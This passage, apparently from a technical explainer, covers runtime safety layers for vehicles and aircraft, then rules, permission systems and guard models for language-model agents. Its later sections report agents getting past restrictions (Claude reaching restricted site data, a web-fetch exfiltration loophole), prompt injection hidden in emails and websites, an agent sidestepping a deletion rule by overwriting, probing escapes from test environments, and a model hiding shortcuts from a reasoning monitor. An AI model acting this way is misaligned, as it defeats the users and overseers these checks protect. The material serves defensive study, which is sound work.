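It gives no limit for step $h+1$, and the designer has to know the probabilities.

When the designer has estimated part of the model from a dataset $D$, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence $\lambda$:

$$\Pr_D\Big[\,\Pr[\text{failure within } h \text{ steps}] \le \varepsilon\,\Big] \ge \lambda.$$

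With $\lambda$ at 95%, up to one dataset in twenty could produce a safety layer that exceeds its limit. This risk does not average out over a fleet. If a company builds a shield from one unlucky dataset and installs it in a thousand drones, all thousand have the same fault.

The weakest kind of guarantee is a record of tests. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound $p$ on the failure rate satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which makes $p$ about $3/n$. This bound applies only to the policy, layer and conditions tested.

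### Small risks and long operation

Suppose a drone has a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure at every step, whatever happened before. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

At ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes of flight. To keep the total risk below 1% over those steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

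Testing cannot easily establish rates that low. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is

$$1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%,$$

so a company with 300 perfect deliveries cannot rule out a rate of nearly ten crashes per thousand.

Commercial aviation sets a much stricter standard. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers have to address any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take over 340 years to log those hours, and a significant change to the software could restart the count. Engineers therefore have to combine tests with proofs and evidence about individual components, and the strength of that evidence depends on its assumptions.

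### The specification names the right failures

A proof can show that a safety layer enforces its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that could go wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specified system is the right one to build. They also quote the view that writing specifications is arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems.

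For an aircraft, "never hit the ground" is an incomplete specification, so the F-16's Auto GCAS has other rules too. It must not start a recovery during refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. A recovery must also never leave the aircraft uncontrollable.

Numerical limits raise similar questions. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a safety filter on simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A run counted as unsafe if, among other things, the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm, applied more than 200 newtons of force or tilted a carried object too far. The tilt limit was 15 degrees in most tasks and 30 degrees in one set. A robot that tilted a cup 20 degrees would therefore exceed the limit in some tasks but not in others, while whether a real cup spilled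 would depend on how full it was.

Hazard analysis, trials and reports of near misses can reveal missing requirements. Auto GCAS records data whenever it activates, which engineers can use to find cases the specification handles badly. These methods do not prove that the list of failures is complete.

### The model covers the real dynamics

In the braking example, the car 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s has 2 m to spare. But suppose the road slopes down towards the wall at a gradient of 2%, which the model leaves out. Gravity then adds about 0.2 m/s² of acceleration, so full braking slows the car by only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². It now needs

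$$\frac{4^2}{2\times 0.8} = 10 \text{ m}$$

and has nothing to spare. A filter that assumes a flat road would let the car coast for half a second. Even with full braking after that, the car would hit the wall at about 2 m/s.

The usual remedy is to include an unknown disturbance $w$ in the model:

$$\dot{s} = f_0(s) + G(s)\,u + G_w(s)\,w, \qquad w \in W.$$

The layer then accepts an action only if it is safe for every $w$ in the set $W$. If $W$ is a range of slopes, the designer of a barrier function needs to check only the two extremes, because the barrier condition is linear in $w$. Allowing for a 2% slope would make the car brake fully from the 10 m state, even on a flat road.

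The guarantee now depends on $W$ being large enough, but a larger $W$ shrinks the safe set. A more detailed model can reduce the uncertainty, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate than the simpler one it replaces. The Bayesian monitor does not rely on a single model, but the true theory must be among its candidates.

In Bolla's tests, small errors in the physics considerably affected how often a filter chose a safe action. Bolla examined decisions where the policy's first proposal was unsafe but some alternatives were safe. On one set of tasks, a filter with a typical position error of 9.4 mm chose a safe alternative 82% of the time. With friction wrong by 10%, the rate was between 64% and 69%.

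Even shields that don't need exact probabilities, like the one for the water tank, rely on a model that includes every possible transition. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that its shielded agent may break the specification if the real system's transition graph differs from the model's.

### The sensors report the true state

Most of the mathematics of safety layers assumes that the monitor has access to the machine's state. A partially observable Markov decision process drops this assumption. The machine receives an observation that depends on the hidden state, and the monitor keeps a probability for each state the machine might be in, called a belief.

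The monitor also needs the sensors' error rates. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates them from labelled data and puts a confidence interval around each one. Its shield allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under every belief consistent with those intervals.

For example, suppose a drone's monitor puts the chance that a street is clear at between 40% and 60%. The camera reports "clear" on 70% to 90% of occasions when a street is clear, and on 20% to 40% when it is blocked. After a report of "clear", the lowest consistent probability is

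$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4} \approx 54\%,$$

and the highest is 87%. If the shield requires at least 60%, it blocks the flight. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 73% and allow it.

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields in simulation. In one task, an aircraft had to follow a runway's centre line using a camera. In another, a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles, but its sensors gave only three different observations across 50 states. A run was "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures, over 200 runs per task.

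| What the shield uses | Runway: failed | Runway: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Past observations, estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Past observations, worst case within intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The worst-case shield failed less often than the one that treated its estimates as exact, but it completed only 53% of runway runs and 14% of grid runs safely. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft that can brake and wait on the ground, but not for one in the air. The worst-case calculation was also too slow for two larger tasks, one of which had only 82 states.

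The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. If each allowed action is safe with probability at least $\beta$, and a safe action keeps the machine in the safe set with probability at least $\gamma$, the chance of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. The highest $\beta$ in the experiments was 0.95, and $\gamma$ was 1. Over the runway task's 20 steps, that guarantees only

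$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

A 99% guarantee would require $\beta$ to be about 0.9995. Even the 36% guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, because it assumes that the true error rates lie within the estimated intervals. If all the data came from clear days, fog could push the error rates outside those intervals.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) handles cases where an attacker can alter the sensor data by a limited amount. It calculates a range that must contain the true state and accepts an action only if it is safe from every state in that range. Suppose the car's sensors report 10 m and 4 m/s, with errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the car is 9.5 m away and moving at 4.2 m/s, with 0.68 m to spare. Coasting for half a second would use 2.1 m, so the filter would reject it.

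This remedy needs a bound on the largest error, and average accuracy is a poor substitute. One camera-based system in Bolla's tests located bystander objects with a median error of 0.56 mm, but a tenth of its errors were above 3.4 mm. The filter lost 6.5 percentage points more of its safety improvement with this system than with random errors of a similar median. Errors in the position of objects the robot was handling also led the filter to calculate, at a quarter of all decisions, that a limit was already broken, which stopped it from intervening.

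### Aircraft with degraded satellite navigation

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested how a filter should handle position data that may be wrong. They simulated about 65 small delivery aircraft at a time on routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, a learned policy on each aircraft chose whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. They counted two aircraft coming within 100 m of each other as a near mid-air collision.

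At full strength, the simulated interference shifted positions by up to 60 m in each coordinate and speeds by up to 2 m/s, always in the way that best hid the danger. Zongo and Wei compared two filters that each calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with an assumed error. The action filter applied a barrier condition to that situation and changed the policy's action if necessary. The observation filter gave that situation to the policy as if it were real and let the policy respond.

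The action filter made almost no difference. The table shows near collisions per episode without a filter and with the observation filter, which assumed errors of up to 70% of full strength. Each figure comes from 100 episodes.

| Strength of interference | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

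Averaged over all the levels tested, the rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02. When there was no interference, near collisions rose from two to eight with the observation filter, but that difference could be due to chance.

Zongo and Wei think the action filter did badly because its rule looks only one second ahead, so it disrupted longer sequences of speed changes the policy had learned. They point out that an action filter can still offer a formal guarantee, whereas an observation filter depends on the policy responding well. In this experiment, however, the action filter predicted each step as if the other aircraft would hold their speed. They were all adjusting it, so a guarantee based on that prediction would not have covered the simulated traffic.

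The observation filter assumes that headings are accurate, so an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a crossing. The filter may also slow traffic, because the policy reacts to dangers that are not there.

### The check finishes in time

A machine keeps moving while its safety layer calculates. If sensing, checking and applying the brakes take a tenth of a second each, a car at 4 m/s travels 1.2 m before it starts to slow down. From the 10 m state, that uses more than half of its 2 m margin.

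The check may also take longest when there is danger. Bolla's filter simulated the policy's first proposal and looked at alternatives only if that proposal was unsafe. On an ordinary eight-core machine, the check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the first proposal was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not. The robot needed a decision every 0.25 seconds, so the filter was at least 20 times too slow when the first proposal was unsafe. The average computing time would not show how long the check takes in these cases.

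Using a faster computer or calculating the safe set in advance may help the check finish in time. The layer should also predict the state at the moment the action will take effect, and base its deadline on the slowest possible check. If the check misses its deadline, the machine can switch to a fallback that the monitor has already approved.

### A safe action exists

Even a monitor that recognises every dangerous action may be unable to prevent a failure if no available action is safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that engineers cannot compute a shield in that case and suggests relaxing the safety requirement if possible. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that agents with perfect sensors can also reach a state where no action is safe.

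Asking the policy for more proposals may not help. In one set of Bolla's tasks, in 43% of the cases where the policy's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 of its proposals were unsafe. The filter could then try two simple fallback movements, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest bystander object. A version of the filter that went straight to these movements whenever the first proposal was unsafe came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on another. Designing a good fallback was therefore more useful than choosing among the policy's own alternatives, at least for the one policy on which Bolla tested this.

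The fallback must also be available where the machine is, unlike the blocked hard shoulder. Landing is sensible for a drone over an empty field, but not for one over a busy motorway.

### The system starts inside the safe set

If an operator switches on the safety layer when the car is 8 m from the wall and travelling at 5 m/s, the car is already certain to crash. An absolute guarantee does not cover this case. The layer should therefore check the state before giving the policy control. A human who hands over control in an emergency may do so too late.

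A disturbance can also push a machine out of its safe set during operation. Whether it can recover depends on how the designer chose the set. Suppose the designer requires a 1 m margin, and a gust reduces the car's margin to 0.5 m. Full braking keeps the margin from shrinking further, so the car stops 0.5 m from the wall. But if the car no longer has enough room to stop, braking can only reduce the speed of the impact. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that steers the machine back towards the safe set, and they mention research on limiting the damage when a collision is inevitable.

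### The monitor and policy do not fail together

Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million decisions. But if a shared sensor fault makes both fail once in 10,000 decisions, dangerous actions get through about 100 times as often, and improving either component separately would barely reduce that rate.

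Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can happen whenever a monitor uses the same position data as the policy, as the action filter did in Zongo and Wei's simulations. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters for a simulated humanoid robot by adding noise to their measured distances or delaying their obstacle data. For one of the filters, even low or medium noise greatly increased the number of collisions. These results are preliminary, but they show that a filter's performance with accurate data is a poor guide to its performance with bad data.

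Learned components can make the same mistakes, even apart from any sensors they share. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a system uses one learned representation both to predict the future and to score actions, both can fail together. In its example, a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. A monitor that relied on the same model would approve the path.

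Separate sensors and different methods make shared failures less likely. The layer can also test its inputs. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that each component is still sending signals and that its data are within a reasonable range. Without such checks, a failed navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, even though this leaves the pilot without protection.

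### What certification asks

The standards organisation ASTM publishes F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers safety layers for aircraft with a complex function, such as a learned policy, that engineers cannot certify by traditional methods. It mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe the reasoning behind its second revision.

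The standard divides a safety layer into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function (the fallback controller). A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how strong the evidence for these components must be. The standard also sets requirements for safe boundaries, for how much of the danger the layer covers, and for the order and timing of events. Engineers adapt these requirements to their own aircraft and verify them. The standard doesn't cover hardware and software integration, which engineers have to handle separately.

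In return, developers can use a policy without the usual evidence about how its software was written, and the standard aims to let them update the policy after certification with little further approval. The burden of proof moves to the safety layer, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" One answer is to verify each component separately, stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Each component's guarantees must then satisfy the assumptions of the components that use its outputs. If a navigation system guarantees its position estimate to within 1 m but the monitor assumes 0.5 m, the aircraft can crash even though both pass their own tests.

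The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. To guard against common-cause failure, it lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant components only if those components are sufficiently independent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun degrades a camera's image. A learned policy with a safety layer can fail in either way.

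### Why the policy still matters

Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety layer should add to engineers' confidence in a system, not replace confidence in the policy. A simple calculation supports them. If the policy creates a dangerous situation $r$ times an hour and the layer fails to resolve a fraction $m$ of them, the failure rate is

$$r \times m \ \text{per hour}.$$

Suppose the layer resolves 98% of dangerous situations. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the same figure for Auto GCAS on the ground collisions it is designed to prevent. If the policy creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, the system fails about once every 50,000 hours. To meet the aviation standard of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the policy could create a dangerous situation only once every 20 million hours. If the policy created one every hour, the layer could miss only one in a billion.

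An absolute guarantee would make $m$ zero, but only while all its assumptions hold. If a policy often approaches the edge of the safe set, an unmodelled slope, a late sensor reading or a weak brake is more likely to cause a failure. The system is less sensitive to errors in the safety layer when the policy rarely needs correcting.

A safety layer also adds components that can fail and software that an attacker can target, and it increases the evidence engineers need for certification. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against one when a simple controller can do the job or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

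## Safety layers for software agents built on language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that operate tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, "send email", with a recipient and a text), and ordinary software carries it out. A safety layer can intercept a tool call much as it intercepts a command to a car's brakes. The rest of the architecture is hard to apply to these agents, because designers rarely have a model that predicts the effects of a tool call, a safe set they can compute or a fallback that does no harm.

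### What carries over from vehicles

Tool calls are a good place for a safety check. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent*, all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls, which have a fixed structure, unlike the model's written reasoning. Checks also add little delay. In tests of AgentSpec, a rule system, checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while a coding agent took an average of 25 seconds to run.

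A safety layer for a software agent cannot use laws of motion to predict how an action will affect an inbox or a company's servers. The effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next. Even on a single computer, no program can determine for every possible script whether running it would delete a file. A shield that blocked every script it could not prove safe would therefore block many harmless ones. The Bayesian monitor weighs several models of the environment against each other, but this requires at least one of them to be roughly right.

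Without a model of the environment, the designer cannot compute a safe set, so most rules for software agents apply to one tool call at a time. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to a shared folder and later saves the company's salary list there. Each call may be acceptable alone, and a monitor that checks them separately will not catch the leak.

A fallback is also hard to find. A car can brake and stay parked, but a software agent may do damage by stopping. For example, an agent might move 1,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the layer stops it after 400, neither database is complete. Some databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, but nothing similar exists for emails the agent has already sent.

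### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which users write rules for agents. The layer applies them as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, and the layer pauses the agent before the action takes effect.
2. The layer looks for rules whose trigger matches the action, such as "transfer money" or "run code". (Other rules respond to a change in the environment or to the end of the task.)
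3. It evaluates each matching rule's conditions. A condition is a short function that returns true or false, and it can use the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
4. If all the conditions are true, the layer responds in the way the rule prescribes. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.
5. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

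One rule makes the layer ask the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. A parent can then send money to their son Bob without interruption, but must confirm a transfer to a new colleague also named Bob.

The researchers tested a coding agent on 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories, using rules they had written by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, which accounted for 58 of the 422 cases, the agent's code did not contain the fault the request had asked for, so there was nothing to catch. The rules flagged about 91% of the remaining cases. Acting as the user, the researchers then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. These results show that the language can express rules against known dangers, but they are weaker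 evidence about dangers that nobody has described.

Safety rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous tasks. Without them, it completed up to 79% of these tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The rules reduced its success rate on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows pouring only onto objects that may get wet, prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. It works well because the robot has only one action for pouring, so a rule on that action covers every case. A coding agent can usually achieve the same effect in many ways, so a rule on one action may not prevent it.

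### A rule about deleting files

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and one large file is the only copy of last year's accounts. The developer has written a rule with these parts:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run code.
- **Check:** the code contains a command that deletes files.
- **Response:** ask the user.

The agent proposes to delete the accounts file. The layer finds the deletion command and asks the user, who refuses. The agent then proposes to overwrite the file with an empty one. This code contains no deletion command, so the check returns false, the layer lets it run, and the accounts are lost.

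The layer enforced the rule correctly, but the rule covers a command rather than the effect the user cares about. The developer could add overwriting to the rule, but the agent would then need permission every time it saved a change to a file. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of check, which searches the code for a deletion command. Their experiment doesn't show how well it works, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 requests to delete sensitive files.

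Rules written by a language model can have similar gaps. In another test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the risky requests, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules failed because they recognised only the files and folders named in the examples and missed others just as important.

A stronger check would look at the code's effects. The layer could run the code on a copy of the disk and compare the files before and after. The accounts would show up as missing or changed, whichever command the agent had used. This is one of the few cases where a software agent's safety layer can have an accurate model, because the model is a copy of the disk itself. However, the layer cannot copy other people's servers, and code that depends on the time or a network connection may behave differently on the copy.

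### When a rule blocks only one route

An agent rewarded for finishing a task is also rewarded for finding another way to finish it when a rule blocks the first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts real unintended actions by the company's model, Claude, into four categories, two of which involve getting around a restriction. In one, Claude reached data that a website had restricted. In the other, it got past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These examples cannot show how often agents behave this way, but they do show that an agent blocked from one route may pursue the task by another.

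Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This closes every route through the live web, including those nobody has thought of, but it also rules out evaluations that need the live web.

Narrower restrictions are more convenient but can have gaps. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only web addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. This rule protects against web pages with hidden instructions to put the user's private data into a new address and visit it, which would send the data to the attacker. Willison explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the rule reliably blocks this direct attempt, but that Ayush Paul found a loophole. Anthropic warns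 in its documentation that some risk remains and, where leaks are a concern, suggests switching the tool off, limiting the number of requests or allowing only known sites.

### Permissions that block by default

AgentSpec allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas Progent, designed by Shi and colleagues, blocks any tool call that its current policy doesn't explicitly allow. (A "policy" here is a list of permissions, not the learned policy that chooses the actions.) A policy for the disk-space task might allow the agent to change files only in a temporary folder, which would block both the deletion of the accounts and the empty replacement. But if the policy also let the agent run any code, the layer would have to check the code itself, and the original problem would return.

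Writing a separate policy for every task would take people too long, so a language model writes it and updates it as the agent works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack. This adds permissions, so it needs approval.
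3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow Slack messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes to allow outgoing email, this again adds a permission, and the approver can refuse.

A separate program, called an SMT solver, decides whether a proposal adds permissions. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. The solver looks for a call that the new policy $P'$ allows and the old one doesn't. If there is no such call, then

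$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and the update takes effect without approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the updates.

This proof covers permissions and does not show that the permitted calls are harmless. It also doesn't guarantee that the set of permitted calls will shrink. If the model had not proposed the limit in step 3, the agent could have posted the summary to anyone on Slack.

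The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent did its proper tasks about as well with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

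In these tests, the system approved every added permission automatically, so the formal guarantee did not contribute to the 1.0% figure, which depended on how well a language model wrote the policies. When the system kept its first policy throughout, which was written before the agent had read any hostile text, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so this review did not take much work.

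*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text might cause an update that loosens those policies. The solver requires user approval for such an update, but this helps only if the user notices the problem. Shi and colleagues accept that users will sometimes approve the wrong thing.

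After blocking a call, Progent by default tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the task. Under a policy that blocks calls by default, any alternative must also be on the list of allowed calls. The same message would encourage the agent to look for commands missing from the list if the policy only listed forbidden ones.

### Guard models

A guard model is a learned monitor, usually another language model, that checks each action. It can apply rules that are hard to express as conditions on a tool's arguments, such as "do not share confidential information". *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines a guard model with formal rules. It uses a language model to extract rules from laws and company policies, and translates them into the temporal logic that shields use. It then groups the rules by the actions they govern and learns a weight for each rule from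 real or simulated data.

When the agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the relevant rules and uses various tools to find out which facts hold, for example whether the user has given consent. It then compares the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't. Each has a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r} \theta_r\, \mathbb{I}[r \text{ holds}]\Big),$$

where $\theta_r$ is the weight of rule $r$ and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. The guard allows the action if its probability minus that of not acting is at least a threshold $\epsilon$.

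Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer's record without consent, and a rule with weight 2 requires consent. Deleting the record breaks the rule, and not deleting it satisfies the rule. If these are the only two possibilities, deleting has probability of about 0.12 and not deleting about 0.88. The difference is $-0.76$, so a guard with $\epsilon = 0$ blocks the deletion. Suppose a second rule, with weight 3, requires the company to delete old records, and this record is old. Deleting it then satisfies the second rule but breaks the first, and not deleting it does the reverse. The probabilities become 0.73 for deleting and 0.27 for not deleting, so the guard allows the deletion.

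One rule can therefore outweigh another, as a reward can outweigh a penalty. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing every rule without exception would block too many harmless actions. They borrowed the comparison of the two situations from control barrier functions, which rely on equations of motion. The guard relies instead on learned weights and its own findings about the facts. If the guard wrongly concludes that the user has consented, its logic will not correct the mistake.

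The tests of the guard used two kinds of attack to produce unsafe behaviour in web agents, one on the agent's own components and the other on the websites it visited. They covered six web environments and seven categories of risk. The guard detected 90.1% of rule violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe behaviour. It outperformed the best earlier guard by 11.3% on this benchmark and by an average of 7.4% on three others.

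Such a guard is less useful when violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 break a rule, and these rates apply to each action. The guard would catch about nine violations and miss one, but it would also flag about 48 harmless actions, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. Missed violations could also become more common if developers kept training the agent with the guard in place, because training can favour violations that the guard misses.

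Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a guard of this kind that the company uses in its own tests. A classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is a reasonable fallback in a test, where little depends on finishing, but it would be riskier for an agent halfway through moving a customer's records.

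### Guards that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a guard can read it for signs of trouble that the tool call alone would not reveal. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can make that less likely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

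*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs.

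The result is a reason not to train a model to satisfy a guard that reads its reasoning. A rule on tool calls does not have this particular weakness. Progent would block an email to a stranger whether or not the model had mentioned planning to send it.

### How much can permissions limit the harm?

The case for strict permissions is that they limit the damage without requiring anyone to know what the model intends. Suppose a shopping agent can make at most ten payments of at most €50 each, and has no other way to spend money. It can then lose at most

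$$10 \times €50 = €500,$$

whether it is honest, mistaken or under an attacker's control. No guard model gives such a bound, because the next violation could be one that it misses.

Progent's rules check the arguments of one call at a time, so a cap of €50 per payment would not limit the total. To limit the total, the layer also needs a counter, like the limit on the number of requests in Anthropic's web fetch tool. The bound also depends on the payment software working as described. One of Anthropic's four categories of unintended actions involved a flaw in a program that let Claude do more than it should have been able to.

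The opposing view is that an agent needs such broad permissions for useful work that limiting them gives little protection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy broad enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while a policy made for one task is too narrow for any other. An agent can also do harm entirely within its permissions. For example, an attacker might persuade the shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, so that it spends all of its €500 badly without exceeding the limit.

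The disagreement is largely about how many tasks have permissions that someone can list in advance. The AgentDojo results suggest that many short office tasks do, because even a policy fixed at the start stopped most attacks without making the agent much less useful. But in those tests the user was honest and the attacker hid instructions in the data. They did not cover an agent whose training leads it to work around the policy. Permissions are harder to list for long programming tasks, because the agent has to run code, edit many files and install software, and nobody knows exactly which ones at the start. If such an agent works in the user's account, it has permission to do almost anything the user can. Running it on a separate machine with a copy of the files and no network access limits what it can affect, but someone then has to check its changes before copying them back.
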